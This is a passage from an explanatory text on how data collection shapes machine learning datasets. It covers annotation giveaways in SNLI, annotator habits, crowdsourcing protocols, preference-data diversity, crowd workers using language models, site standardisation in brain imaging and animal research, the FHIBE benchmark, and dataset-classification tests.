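The giveaways made models look better at inference than they were. The best model that Gururangan and colleagues tested scored 86.5 per cent on SNLI overall, but 72.7 per cent on the pairs that the simple classifier had got wrong without the caption. Deleting the easy pairs would not have solved the problem. If a team removes every contradiction containing "no", the word remains mostly in neutral and true sentences, and becomes a new giveaway for those. Researchers were still working around the original giveaways in 2026, when *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* described a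 training method that gives less weight to the easy pairs. The paper lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the main signs of contradiction.

### Patterns copied from the examples

Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, tested whether instructions cause such patterns. They obtained the instructions for 14 language datasets, mostly collections of questions, and identified the most common wording among the examples in each set of instructions. On average, that wording appeared in 72.7 per cent of the examples and about 60 per cent of the items workers wrote. For one dataset of questions about the duration of events, all three examples contained "how long", as did 87.6 per cent of the workers' questions.

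"How long" is also the natural way to ask about duration, so this match alone doesn't prove that workers copied the examples. Parmar and colleagues therefore ran a small experiment in which graduate students wrote questions from instructions with or without examples. The students used "how long" in 68 per cent of duration questions when the instructions included examples and in 38 per cent when they didn't. In a second task, the share of questions using "What is the name" was 32 per cent with examples and 8 per cent without. The differences are large, although only ten people took part and they were not crowd workers. The first result also suggests that somewhat more than half of the "how long" questions would have appeared without the examples.

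How much accuracy the models lost depended on which questions they were trained on. One model trained only on questions with the common pattern scored 75.7 on test questions with that pattern and 31.8 on the others. Models trained on all the questions had much smaller gaps, averaging about 7 per cent for a medium-sized model and 3 per cent for a larger one. Current models are far larger, so they may lose little accuracy. But if most of a dataset's questions have the same wording, a good score is still evidence of a narrower skill than the dataset's name suggests.

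Giving workers more examples does not necessarily help. In five of the datasets, the pattern was more common in the workers' questions than in the instructions, and most of those five had given workers more examples than average. Parmar and colleagues recommend showing each worker a different random selection from a varied pool of examples. They did not test this, but it should at least stop everyone from copying the same sentence.

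### Models that learn individual writers

Many teams find a few reliable workers and have them write most of a dataset. For OpenBookQA, 84 people wrote 5,457 multiple-choice science questions, and one person wrote 24 per cent of them. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) investigated whether models learn the habits of such people, using OpenBookQA, MultiNLI and the general-knowledge dataset CommonsenseQA.

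When a model was told who had written each item, its accuracy rose from 52.2 to 56.4 per cent on OpenBookQA and from 82.9 to 84.5 per cent on MultiNLI. A smaller rise on CommonsenseQA could have been chance. Knowing who wrote a question helps a model if that writer has a habit, such as making the correct option the longest, even though it doesn't help with the science. Models could also often identify the most productive writers from the text alone, though they did this poorly on MultiNLI.

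The researchers then tested models on questions by people who had written nothing in the training data. For five groups of five OpenBookQA writers, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than when the questions were divided at random. These figures are imprecise, because each group had written only about 45 to 130 questions. The new writers might also have written harder questions. To check this, Geva and colleagues took the most productive writers one at a time and moved 10% to 30% of each writer's questions into the training data. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. If the questions had simply been hard, a few examples from the same person would not have helped so much.

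MultiNLI showed almost no such improvement. It had over 400,000 items, spread more evenly among its 380 writers, which may be why individual habits mattered less. Geva and colleagues recommend that no one who writes training items should also write test items. This leaves the habits in the data but stops them from raising the test score. The team only has to store a code for each item's writer and divide the data by writer.

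### A trial of four protocols

These studies mostly analysed finished datasets. In *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*, Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) instead randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to one of four protocols for the same job. The workers read a passage and wrote two questions about it, each with four answer choices. Each protocol produced about 1,500 questions.

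In the baseline protocol, workers received the instructions and started writing. In the second, they also had to explain their reasoning for each question. The other two began with a tutorial, followed by three short rounds of writing. After each round, the workers received feedback and only the best continued. Researchers did the grading in one of these protocols, and workers did most of it in the other.

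| Protocol | Human lead over a model, in points | Model's accuracy without the question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 7.0 | 69.9% | $1.75 |
| Written explanations | 5.5 | 57.9% | $2.00 |
| Feedback mostly from workers | 9.7 | 57.7% | $5.00 |
| Feedback from researchers | 13.9 | 52.0% | $3.76 |

The first column of results covers only questions on which every human checker agreed, so a wide gap between people and the model means that the questions were clear to people but hard for the model. For the second column, the model received the passage and the possible answers but not the question. Random guessing would score 25 per cent, and a higher score means that the answers reveal which one is right.

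Feedback from researchers worked best on both measures. That protocol combined a tutorial, feedback and selection of workers, so the trial cannot separate their effects. Feedback from other workers cost more and helped less, probably because the workers graded inconsistently. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, they scored 0.33, compared with 0.65 for the researchers. Written explanations made the answers harder to guess but did not make the questions harder overall. In a sample of 100 explanations, about 48 were copies or near-copies of others.

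Even the best protocol left clues to the correct answers. They tended to be longer than wrong ones in all four datasets, and a rule based on length alone scored 34.3 per cent on the questions written with researchers' feedback, about the same as on the baseline questions. Strict selection also reduced the number of writers. Only 20 per cent of the workers who finished the tutorial reached the final round, and a smaller group makes it easier for a model to learn individual writers' habits. The researchers were also aiming for difficult questions, which are not necessarily the ones real readers would ask.

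The trial does not show how much to pay contributors. Nangia and colleagues aimed for at least $15 an hour in every protocol, and they describe their success as only weak evidence for fair wages. Low piece rates plausibly encourage formulaic writing, since workers who write faster earn more, but a team would have to vary only the rate to measure this effect.

### Choosing between a chat model's answers

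Developers of chat models also collect people's preferences. A contributor picks the best of several answers to the same request, and the developers train the model to produce more answers like it. Contributors can choose only from the answers they see, so the method of generating those answers can bias the result before anyone chooses.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, asked 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose between answers to everyday requests. The researchers had prepared some of the answers to reflect opposing values, such as religious tradition and secular reason, or personal freedom and security. For example, one answer to someone grieving might mention the support of their faith, while another might say only that healing takes time. People's choices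 varied widely within every country, but when 21 language models were given the same requests in English, nearly all of them gave answers that reflected secular and individualist values. Only 41 per cent of the participants had average preferences within the range that the models covered.

Developers usually generate each candidate answer separately, from one model or several. On average, only 15 per cent of sets of four answers produced this way included one with traditional values. If contributors then choose a secular answer, developers can't tell whether they preferred it or had no traditional one to choose. Zhang and colleagues instead asked a single model to write four answers together and make them represent diverse values. This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60 per cent.

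The researchers then trained models to favour particular values using both kinds of sets. Ordinary sets barely changed the models, even when the answers came from 21 different models. After training on the more varied sets, the models' answers matched the intended values better than the original model's in about 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. A language model, rather than people, picked the preferred answers and judged the results. The experiment therefore shows that varied candidate answers let a model learn a wider range of preferences, but it does not show that users would be more satisfied.

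Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. About two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. HH, an older preference dataset, had 115 annotators and was entirely in English. Community Alignment's contributors received training and earned between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten people rated each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see where contributors disagree instead of treating one person's choice as everyone's.

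However, the contributors came from a data-labeling platform, and only 2,215 of them belong to subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. Those subsets are not balanced by education, and an imbalance in education was one source of error in the vaccination surveys. The range of answers still depends on what a language model treats as diverse.

Contributors might also prefer answers that agree with them. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found little sign of this in Community Alignment. In its English comparisons, the chosen answer was more agreeable than the rejected one 16.5 per cent of the time and less agreeable 15.7 per cent of the time. The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining two-thirds of comparisons, so people had fairly few opportunities to show this preference.

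### Contributors who use language models

Some contributors now have a language model write for them. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West, 2023), an early study, estimated that 33 to 46 per cent of Mechanical Turk workers had used one to summarise texts.

More recent figures vary widely between recruitment sites. In July and August 2025, Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recruited people for a five-minute survey about drones and privacy. They recorded typing, copying and pasting, and asked at the end whether participants had used AI. They counted participants as AI users if they admitted it, copied survey text and then pasted in text from elsewhere, or pasted something for every written answer. By these criteria, 8 per cent of participants had used a language model on Prolific, a site popular with academic researchers, compared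 with 83.7 per cent on Mechanical Turk. Each group had only about 50 people, and Xu and Malkin had no independent proof of who used AI, but neither problem could plausibly explain such a large difference.

Prolific's own 2026 study gave lower figures. *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), a blog post, reports that Prolific's researchers judged that chatbots had probably completed fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 survey responses on 12 platforms, though about 16 per cent on Mechanical Turk. The study counted only surveys that a chatbot completed, whereas Xu and Malkin also counted people who used AI for some of their answers. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026), the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that Prolific has a financial stake in the outcome and has not let outside researchers use its detection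 tool.

Self-reports are a third measure. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that nearly a third of about 800 Prolific users said they had used language models in some of their survey work, but fewer than 10 per cent did so very frequently. Someone who does this occasionally would count in that third, but a check of a single survey would probably miss them.

AI-written answers introduce collection bias because they differ from human ones in consistent ways. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would like to have dinner with. Sixteen of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, most often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with one of the other 153 participants. When asked how drone operators should handle their data, suspected AI users were much less likely to say it should be deleted.

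*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers through crowdsourcing sites. Of those 100, 44 had noticed AI use. The share across the field could be lower, because researchers worried about the issue were probably more likely to respond, or higher, because some may have missed AI use in their own data. Of the 44, 28 had treated unusually fast work as a warning sign. But in Xu and Malkin's data, suspected AI users were no faster than other participants, and their median time was longer.

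Measures to prevent participants from using AI have had mixed results. Xu and Malkin detected no AI use among 50 Prolific participants whom they asked not to use it, and suspected four of the 50 who received no such request, a difference that could be chance. When they blocked copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell to at least 27.5 per cent, but 29.4 per cent of participants gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Choosing another recruitment site for the Mechanical Turk group would probably have improved the data more than any rule in the instructions.

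Having a language model write the sentences instead of workers would not have prevented SNLI's problem. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024), language models wrote the sentences for a version of the task. Classifiers that received only those sentences again did much better than always guessing the most common label, and the giveaways seemed similar across models.

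### What teams report about their annotators

Readers often can't find out how a team prepared its contributors. In *Annotation Practices in Societally Impactful Machine Learning Applications*, a bachelor's thesis at TU Delft, Lupșa (2025) examined datasets used in highly cited papers from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In their documentation, 48 per cent of the datasets lacked details about annotator training, 43 per cent gave no measure of agreement between annotators, and 41 per cent did not describe how the team screened annotators. Reporting on these points was not substantially better for the more recently used datasets.

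The thesis measured only what papers reported, so some teams may have trained their annotators without mentioning it. Of the 28 dataset papers that described no training, 20 mentioned written guidelines. Some datasets had no human annotators, so the gaps may be larger among the datasets that had them.

Agreement figures would not have revealed the problem with SNLI. Its makers used a method designed for high agreement, and people can easily agree that "Nobody is outside" contradicts a caption about a crowded beach. Agreement mainly measures random error, but the wording that gave away the labels came from habits that many workers shared. To find those habits, outsiders need the instructions, including the examples, and a writer code for each item.

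### Instructions and pilot rounds

A team collecting SNLI again would still need examples to explain the three labels, but it should show different examples to different workers. It could ask workers to vary how they contradict a caption and tell them that it will check for repeated formulas. It should also tell workers whether they can use AI. If some use is allowed, Velutharambath and colleagues recommend giving concrete examples of permitted and forbidden uses and asking workers to disclose what they did. Using AI to correct grammar may be harmless when a task asks for facts, but not when the dataset is meant to capture how people write.

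The protocol should set the recruitment site, the pay, the screening test, the maximum number of items each person can write, and the rules for excluding people. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), which collected judgements of posts about well-being, gives a usable example. Each batch of 30 posts contained three that told participants which label to select, and the researchers excluded anyone who failed two of them. They also prohibited AI, blocked known automated browsers and flagged participants who copied text. Language models can pass ordinary attention checks, so the checks mainly catch careless people.

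A pilot round lets a team test the instructions while they are still easy to change. Nangia and colleagues note that most teams run pilots but rarely publish the findings, and that pilots are usually too small to support firm conclusions. A more useful pilot would randomly assign workers to one of two versions of the instructions. The team would then count the most common words and openings under each label, and measure how well a model predicts the label from the written sentence alone. If 30 of 100 contradictions mention sleep and almost none of the other sentences do, the team can change the examples or give the writers feedback before paying for another half a million sentences.

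The protocol should state in advance which results would require a change, because a team under deadline pressure may otherwise decide that 30 is acceptable. It should also exclude pilot items written under abandoned instructions from the final dataset, or at least label them, since they contain the patterns the new instructions are meant to prevent.

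## Deciding what to hold constant and what to vary

A common protocol can make every site measure the same way, but the sites may then all make the same error. Suppose three clinics take the blood pressure of a patient whose true reading is 120. Each clinic's method has a different error, and they report 124, 118 and 121. These readings disagree, but their average is only 1 too high. The clinics then adopt a shared protocol that specifies the cuff and the patient's posture, and this method happens to read 3 too high. All three now report 123, so their readings agree, but the average is 3 too high.

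### What agreement is good for

Whether the clinics have gained anything depends on how they use the readings. If they want an average, they are worse off, with an error of 3 instead of 1. If they care about the reading of a single patient who might visit any of them, a common measure is the average squared error:

average squared error = (average error)² + variance between clinics

The mean squared error rose slightly, from 1² + 6 = 7 before the protocol to 3² + 0 = 9 after it. If the shared method had read only 2 too high, the error would have fallen to 4. Individual readings would then have been more accurate overall, but their average would still have been less accurate than before.

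Standardisation helps most with comparisons. Suppose a patient's true blood pressure rises from 120 to 130 between a visit to the first clinic and a visit to the second. The old methods give readings of 124 and 128, an apparent rise of 4. The shared method gives 123 and 133, and the rise of 10 is correct because the constant error cancels out. A shared method also stops a model from using differences between clinics as a shortcut to the diagnosis. But a model trained on readings that are all 3 too high may make mistakes at a fourth clinic whose equipment is accurate.

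The clinics are also less likely to notice an error they all share. If they report 124, 118 and 121 for the same patient, they have a reason to check their equipment, but if they all report 123, they don't. To find a shared error, they have to measure something whose true value is known. For magnetic resonance imaging (MRI), technicians scan a phantom, an inanimate object that stands in for the patient. According to *A standard system phantom for magnetic resonance imaging*, a standard phantom should have stable, precisely defined properties and be traceable to the international system of units. No such object exists for a construct like toxicity, so the makers of a dataset of toxic comments could at best compare their labels with those from a differently designed collection.

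### Brain scans under a shared protocol

The Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI) has one of the most thorough protocols in any field that supplies data for machine learning. Since the early 2000s it has tracked brain shrinkage in people with and without Alzheimer's disease, using MRI scanners at more than 50 sites in the United States and Canada. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging in ADNI* (Jack, Barnes and colleagues, 2015) describes how the imaging team wrote instructions for the scanners of all three main manufacturers and tested each scanner before use and after upgrades. A program checked the settings in every image file against the protocol, and a technologist looked at every scan. If a scan failed, the site repeated it.

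Scanning a phantom at each site exposed errors that the sites had missed. *Measurement of MRI scanner performance with the ADNI phantom* lists a miscalibrated alignment laser and sites that had misidentified their own hardware.

Scanners still differed under this protocol. Kruggel, Turner and Muftuler (2009), in *Impact of scanner hardware and imaging protocol on image quality*, analysed 1,073 ADNI scans, including repeat scans of 41 people on the same scanner and of 172 people on different ones. The variance of the measured brain volumes was up to ten times greater when the scanner changed, so the typical discrepancy was up to about three times as large. This matters because the effects of interest are small. Kruggel and colleagues put the difference in brain volume between Alzheimer's patients and healthy people at 2.2 per cent, and the normal loss with age at 0.17 per cent a year. They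 concluded that repeat scans under the same conditions were reliable enough to follow changes in one person. ADNI had no comparison group of sites working without the protocol, so these figures do not show how much larger the differences would have been without it.

Some researchers nevertheless treat the protocol as sufficient. *FastSurfer-Based Brain Morphometry and Machine-Learning Classification Across the Alzheimer's Disease Spectrum*, published in September 2026, used ADNI scans from three manufacturers and two magnet strengths. Its statistical models included neither manufacturer nor magnet strength, and the researchers applied no further harmonisation (statistical corrections that make data from different sites more alike).

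In *Detect and Correct Bias in Multi-Site Neuroimaging Datasets*, Wachinger, Rieckmann and Pölsterl (2020) pooled 35,320 brain scans from 17 studies, including ADNI, and trained a classifier to tell which study a healthy person's scan came from. The classifier was given only the volumes and thicknesses of brain regions, which ought to depend on the person and not the scanner. It was right 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent by chance. Some of this accuracy came from differences in who the studies recruited, since a classifier given only age and sex was right 37.9 per cent of the time.

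The classifier hardly ever confused scans from the Human Connectome Project, which scanned young adults at a single site under a strict protocol, with scans from other studies. It made many more errors on a collection that covered many sites and a wide range of ages. Strict uniformity had made the project's scans more distinctive, and a model trained only on those scans would learn from just one narrow kind of data.

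The researchers then tried several corrections that used only the volumes. To check whether a correction also removed real biological variation, they looked at the ventricles, which grow with age, and the hippocampus, which shrinks.

| Correction | Scans assigned to the right study | Relationship between volumes and age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | as measured |
| Same average and spread for every site | 43% | almost gone |
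| ComBat, preserving age and sex effects | 50% | little changed |
| ComBat, also removing variation common to all brain measures | 45% | slightly stronger |

Giving every site the same average hid the source best, but it would make a site that scanned only children look the same as one that scanned only pensioners. ComBat, which mostly lowered accuracy in the Valencia group's pathology experiments, did better here. A model trained on 16 of the studies to predict age, then tested on the remaining one, made smaller errors after ComBat. Part of this gain may be artificial, because the researchers' version of ComBat uses people's recorded ages to decide which differences to preserve. No correction lowered the classifier's accuracy to the 37.9 per cent that age and sex would explain, so traces of the original studies remained.

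Correcting data afterwards is therefore a poor replacement for a protocol, and *The Canadian Dementia Imaging Protocol* likewise argues for standardising the scanning itself. But Jack and colleagues explain that ADNI deliberately included several manufacturers, scanner types and software versions because future drug trials would have the same mixture. Researchers could then develop measurements that worked despite these differences. One team adapted its measure of brain shrinkage to differences in image brightness and estimated that a trial would need about 20 per cent fewer patients as a result. The team would have had no reason to make this improvement, and no way to test it, if all the data had come from one perfect scanner.

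### The dispute over uniform animal experiments

Animal researchers have debated the value of uniformity for much longer. Textbooks recommend genetically similar animals in identical housing, because researchers can detect smaller effects when the animals vary less. Karp (2018), in *Reproducible preclinical research*, summarises the opposing view that standardisation can produce results that hold only under one set of conditions. A drug that works in young mice in bare cages may not work in older mice with nesting material, and researchers who test it only in the first group won't find this out.

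Laboratories also can't standardise everything. In *Genetics of mouse behavior* (1999), three laboratories tested the same strains of mice with the same apparatus and procedures, and still found systematic differences in behaviour between laboratories. In some tests, the size of the difference between strains depended on the laboratory. Noise, smells, gut bacteria and the staff who handle the animals vary between buildings.

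Voelkl, Vogt and colleagues (2018), in *Reproducibility of preclinical animal research improves with heterogeneity of study samples*, estimated how much it helps to spread an experiment across laboratories. They took 50 published studies of whether cooling reduces brain damage after a stroke in rodents. On average, cooling reduced the damaged volume by 47.8 per cent, which they treated as the true effect. They then simulated 100,000 experiments with 24 animals each, drawing the animals' results from one study or from several, with each study representing one laboratory. The 95 per cent confidence interval contained the true effect in 48 per cent of experiments with one laboratory, 73 per cent with two and 87 per cent with four.

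Adding animals at a single laboratory made the interval miss the true effect more often, because it became narrower but stayed centred on that laboratory's own result. The large vaccination surveys had failed in the same way. Using more laboratories also made the interval contain the true effect more often for all 12 of the other treatments the researchers examined.

Variation makes very small experiments more likely to miss a real effect. With 12 animals in total, spreading them over three laboratories instead of one raised that chance from 30 to 36 per cent. The three clinics also illustrate a weakness in the simulation. Voelkl and colleagues defined the truth as the average of the published studies, so any error that most of the laboratories shared would be part of that "truth". Their result shows that several laboratories together come closer than one does to the field's average, which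 may itself be wrong.

Real experiments that deliberately varied conditions have had weaker results. In *Effect of Population Heterogenization on the Reproducibility of Mouse Behavior* (2011), six laboratories each tested mice both under uniform conditions and with age and cage furnishings varied. Variation tended to make the laboratories' results more alike, but large differences remained. *Using mice from different breeding sites fails to improve replicability of results* (2023) found no benefit from ordering mice from five breeders instead of one, probably because the breeder had little effect on most of the outcomes. Varying a condition is useful only if it affects the results, so a team has to find out which conditions do.

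### An experiment with varied training data

In *Designing Data* (2023), Hopkins, Hohman and colleagues directly tested the value of variation for machine learning. The team, from Apple and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wanted a phone to use its motion sensors to recognise which hand someone was typing with. Before collecting any data, they wrote down which characteristics might matter and what distribution of each they expected. This led them to measure hand size, phone size and nail length, and to have people type while walking, sitting, standing and lying in three positions.

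They collected data in three waves from 33 employees of a large technology company, comparing the results with the plan after each wave. At first, no participants were over 38, and none were Black or Indigenous. Later waves widened the age range but only partly corrected the racial imbalance. The proportion of left-handed people matched that of the American population exactly, as planned. The researchers then decided this had been the wrong target, because a model might need equal numbers of left- and right-handed people to learn both well.

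To measure the effect of variety, the researchers trained some models on data from every group and others on data that left one group out, such as people with small hands. Each comparison used the same number of training examples and the same test data. The models with the most varied data almost always did best. When they left out one combination of hand and lying position, accuracy on that combination fell below chance. Leaving out an activity or an age group generally lowered performance more than leaving out a hand size, gender or race.

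The results for activities are the most convincing, because the same people performed all of them. For age or race, the researchers split the data by typing trial, not by person, so the models trained on varied data had probably seen other trials by the people in the test. Some of their advantage may have come from recognising individuals, as models did with the question writers in Geva and colleagues' study. The experiment supports covering more conditions, but because the researchers cut the narrower datasets from the planned one, it does not show that a team with a plan covers more conditions than a team without one.

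Hopkins and colleagues also used a partly trained model to find examples unlike most of those it had learned from. Many were faulty recordings, some probably made when people dropped the phone. But recordings from an Asian woman with small hands and a large phone were just as unfamiliar to the model as very noisy ones. When the team automatically deleted the least familiar 0.1 per cent, it lost rare but valid examples, and later improvements were smaller than when people had reviewed the deletions. A protocol of discarding outliers can therefore remove variation that a team worked to collect.

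### FHIBE, a dataset built to a detailed specification

The Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), from Sony's AI division, combines strict rules with deliberate variation on a larger scale. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature*, describes 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. The dataset is meant for testing, not training, models that detect, outline or recognise people.

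Some rules applied to every photograph. The camera had to date from 2011 or later, have at least 8 megapixels and record its settings in the file. Contributors could not use filters, digital zoom or other editing. Each person could submit at most ten pictures, and the head had to be visible in all of them. Other rules required variety. If someone took two pictures less than a week apart, the clothes, place and time of day had to differ, and the companies that recruited contributors had to meet minimum percentages for different poses. Contributors could use their own devices, and the dataset includes 785 camera models.

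Contributors reported their own age, pronouns and ancestry, so nobody had to guess them from a face. Every label carries a code for the annotator who made or checked it. Contributors signed consent forms written to meet European privacy law, and they can withdraw their pictures at any time without losing their pay. Sony has committed to replacing withdrawn pictures as far as possible. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage.

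These records let Xiang and colleagues investigate why models failed, as well as for whom. Face recognition was less accurate for people who use "she", and the researchers traced this to greater variation in those people's hairstyles. A developer could respond by making the model less sensitive to hair, without collecting more women's faces. In another test, models that find people in a picture did better on darker skin in FHIBE but better on lighter skin in FACET, an older dataset. The record of visible body parts helped explain this difference. One such model's accuracy depended on how much of the body was visible, and it did not differ significantly by skin tone among FHIBE pictures that showed most of the body.

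The protocol introduced biases of its own. Contributors had to pass a short English test to ensure they could understand the consent form, which excluded people in all 81 countries who don't read English. About 45 per cent of the pictures come from Africa but only 0.3 per cent from low-income countries. The rules about visibility also produced large, well-centred figures, and models often scored higher on FHIBE than on datasets taken from the web, so a model that does well on FHIBE may still fail on pictures of a crowded street. On a statistical measure of visual variety, FHIBE scored 70, compared with 86 to 151 for three web datasets and 29 to 42 for two earlier datasets collected with consent.

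Checking for fraud also changed which people the dataset covered. The recruiting companies paid more for hard-to-find groups, such as older people, which gave some contributors a reason to submit strangers' photographs. The team removed 3,848 suspicious pictures, which disproportionately showed older people and people with lighter skin. In a random sample of 400 of the remaining contributors, it found 14 whose pictures were already online.

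To build FHIBE, Sony paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures and about $450,000 more for quality checks, legal work and software. That comes to roughly $74 for each picture in the final dataset, not counting the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers who worked on it. GeoDE's pictures cost only about a dollar each, but they show objects and needed far fewer labels. Even at FHIBE's size, the median combination of age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone has only nine pictures, so many of the finer comparisons are impossible.

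### A working rule

ADNI and FHIBE both kept their definitions, procedures and records the same everywhere, and allowed or required variation in conditions that would also vary in use. This rule is reasonable for most collections, but applying it requires knowing what the data will be used for. A survey that compares litter in two countries and a dataset for training a phone app to recognise litter need different protocols, even if both are photographs of streets.

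| Choice | Comparing two countries | Training a phone app |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as litter | one definition | one definition |
| Streets | a random draw in each country | a random draw wherever people will use the app, plus extra streets with rare kinds of litter |
| Camera | one model | many phones, old and new |
| Light and weather | the same hours and a similar mix in both countries | sun, rain, dusk and street lighting |
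| Records | device, time, place and surveyor for every picture | the same |

The conditions that vary must not correlate with the labels, as they would if surveyors used the old phones mainly on dirty streets. Six phones, four kinds of light, and clean or dirty streets make 48 combinations, so a team planning 4,800 pictures can take 100 of each. Every further condition multiplies the number of combinations, and covering them all soon becomes impractical. The team can then assign phones to streets at random, which keeps phone and litter roughly unrelated without filling every combination. A pilot can show which conditions affect the results enough to be worth varying.

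The team could also keep one phone's pictures out of training and use them to test whether the app works on an unfamiliar camera. That test would not reveal an error common to all the phones, such as cigarette ends going uncounted because surveyors always photograph from head height. To find such an error, someone would have to pick up and count the litter on a few dozen of the streets.

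## Testing a dataset for traces of its collection

Unlike the litter surveyors, most teams cannot check their data against a true count. Measuring how far a set of photographs departs from the visual world would require a faithful sample of that world. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) pointed out that such a sample would be another dataset, possibly with its own biases, and used two indirect tests instead. *Dataset classification* trains a model to tell which dataset an item comes from. A *cross-dataset test* trains a model on one dataset and tests it on another. Other researchers use a *partial-input test*, in which a model is given only a part of each item that should not be enough for the task.

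### Guessing which dataset an image comes from

In dataset classification, researchers draw equal-sized random samples from two or more datasets, train a model on some of the items to predict which dataset each came from, and test it on the rest. If the datasets were random samples of one population, collected and processed identically, the model would do no better than chance. Accuracy above chance therefore shows that the datasets differ in some way.

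It doesn't show how much the difference matters. With equal samples from two datasets, the best accuracy any model can reach is

(1 + D) / 2

where D is half the sum of the absolute differences between the datasets' shares of each kind of item. Suppose outdoor scenes make up 60 per cent of one dataset and 40 per cent of the other, and the two are otherwise alike. D is then (0.2 + 0.2) / 2, or 0.2. The best model assigns every outdoor picture to the first dataset and every indoor one to the second, and is right 60 per cent of the time. That is not far above chance, although the first dataset has half as many outdoor scenes again as the second. Now suppose that the two datasets show exactly the same things, but every file in one of them has a faint watermark. D is 1, and a model can score 100 per cent. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint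 Propagation Through Training*, acknowledge a related weakness of the test when datasets mix the same sources in different proportions. The test also cannot reveal a gap that both datasets share, such as a lack of pictures from Africa.

Torralba and Efros tried dataset classification on 12 datasets popular in object recognition research. They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each and tested it on 300 others. It identified the correct dataset 39 per cent of the time, against 8 per cent by chance. Some of this accuracy was expected, since some datasets concentrated on street scenes and others on single objects. The researchers therefore repeated the test using only cars cropped from the images in five of the datasets. The classifier was right 61 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent by chance. The cars differed between datasets; Caltech-101 mostly showed them from the side,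 for instance, and ImageNet had many racing cars.

### The test on modern web datasets

Image datasets have since become far larger, and many of their creators have tried to make them more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test on YFCC (100 million photographs from Flickr), CC (12 million captioned images from the web) and DataComp (a billion captioned images from Common Crawl). A network trained on a million images from each identified the source of new images 84.7 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance.

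The result also held for other combinations of datasets. Liu and He tested all 20 combinations of three datasets from a list of six, and accuracy exceeded 80 per cent in 16 of them. The lowest accuracy, 62.8 per cent, came from a combination that included both DataComp and LAION, which both draw on Common Crawl and keep images that CLIP scores as matching their captions. A network could even distinguish ImageNet's test images from those of ImageNet-v2 with 81.8 per cent accuracy, although ImageNet-v2 was an attempt to repeat ImageNet's procedure.

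Even a network with 7,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, scored 72.4 per cent on the original three datasets. A standard image network has about 25 million parameters. Twenty machine learning researchers, who could browse labeled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4 per cent on the same task, and only two of them scored above 50.

Liu and He also checked whether the network was just memorising images. They made three pretend datasets by drawing images at random from YFCC. With 10,000 images in each, a network could learn to label every training image correctly, but with 100,000 the training failed. Networks with perfect training scores labelled only about 33 per cent of new images correctly. With the real datasets, training on more images improved scores on new images. The real datasets must therefore differ in ways that recur from image to image.

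The control does not show what those differences are. Liu and He suspected faint technical marks, such as those left by file compression, and tried to destroy them by blurring, recolouring or shrinking the images, or adding noise. Accuracy fell but stayed well above chance. It was still 68.4 per cent when they reduced each image to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that technical marks were not the main cause.

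### The challenge from image resolution

Saleknia and Sabokrou argued in *What Are We Really Measuring?* (April 2026) that Liu and He had overlooked a trace that is harder to remove, left by the images' original size. Typical image sizes differ between YFCC, CC and DataComp. Before training, a program resizes every image, usually to 224 by 224 pixels, so a network cannot read the original size directly. But shrinking a large photograph discards fine detail, while enlarging a small one fills the gaps with smooth, invented pixels. A network can learn to infer the original size from the resulting differences in texture. Blurring or recolouring every picture does not remove these differences.

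Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks of different designs on the same task as Liu and He, and the networks reached 84 to 87 per cent accuracy. They then gave the networks artificial textures that depicted nothing. Of 1,000 textures generated at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned between 746 and 831 to DataComp. Of 1,000 at 640 by 640 pixels, a common size in CC, they assigned between 493 and 571 to CC. Without any useful cue, they would be expected to assign about 333 in each case.

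Two further experiments altered the real images. In the first, the researchers shrank every image to 112 by 112 pixels and then enlarged it to 224 by 224, and accuracy fell to between 68 and 72 per cent. In the second, they subtracted a shrunken and re-enlarged copy of each image from the original, which left only what resizing changes. Networks trained on these differences scored 88 to 89 per cent, slightly more than with whole images.

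These experiments show convincingly that networks can use size, but they don't show that networks use little else. The textures had no content for the networks to use, so the first experiment can't show how much networks rely on size in a real photograph. Shrinking a picture to 112 pixels removes real detail along with the marks of resizing. The subtracted images still contain content, because resizing changes a picture most at sharp edges, which outline the objects.

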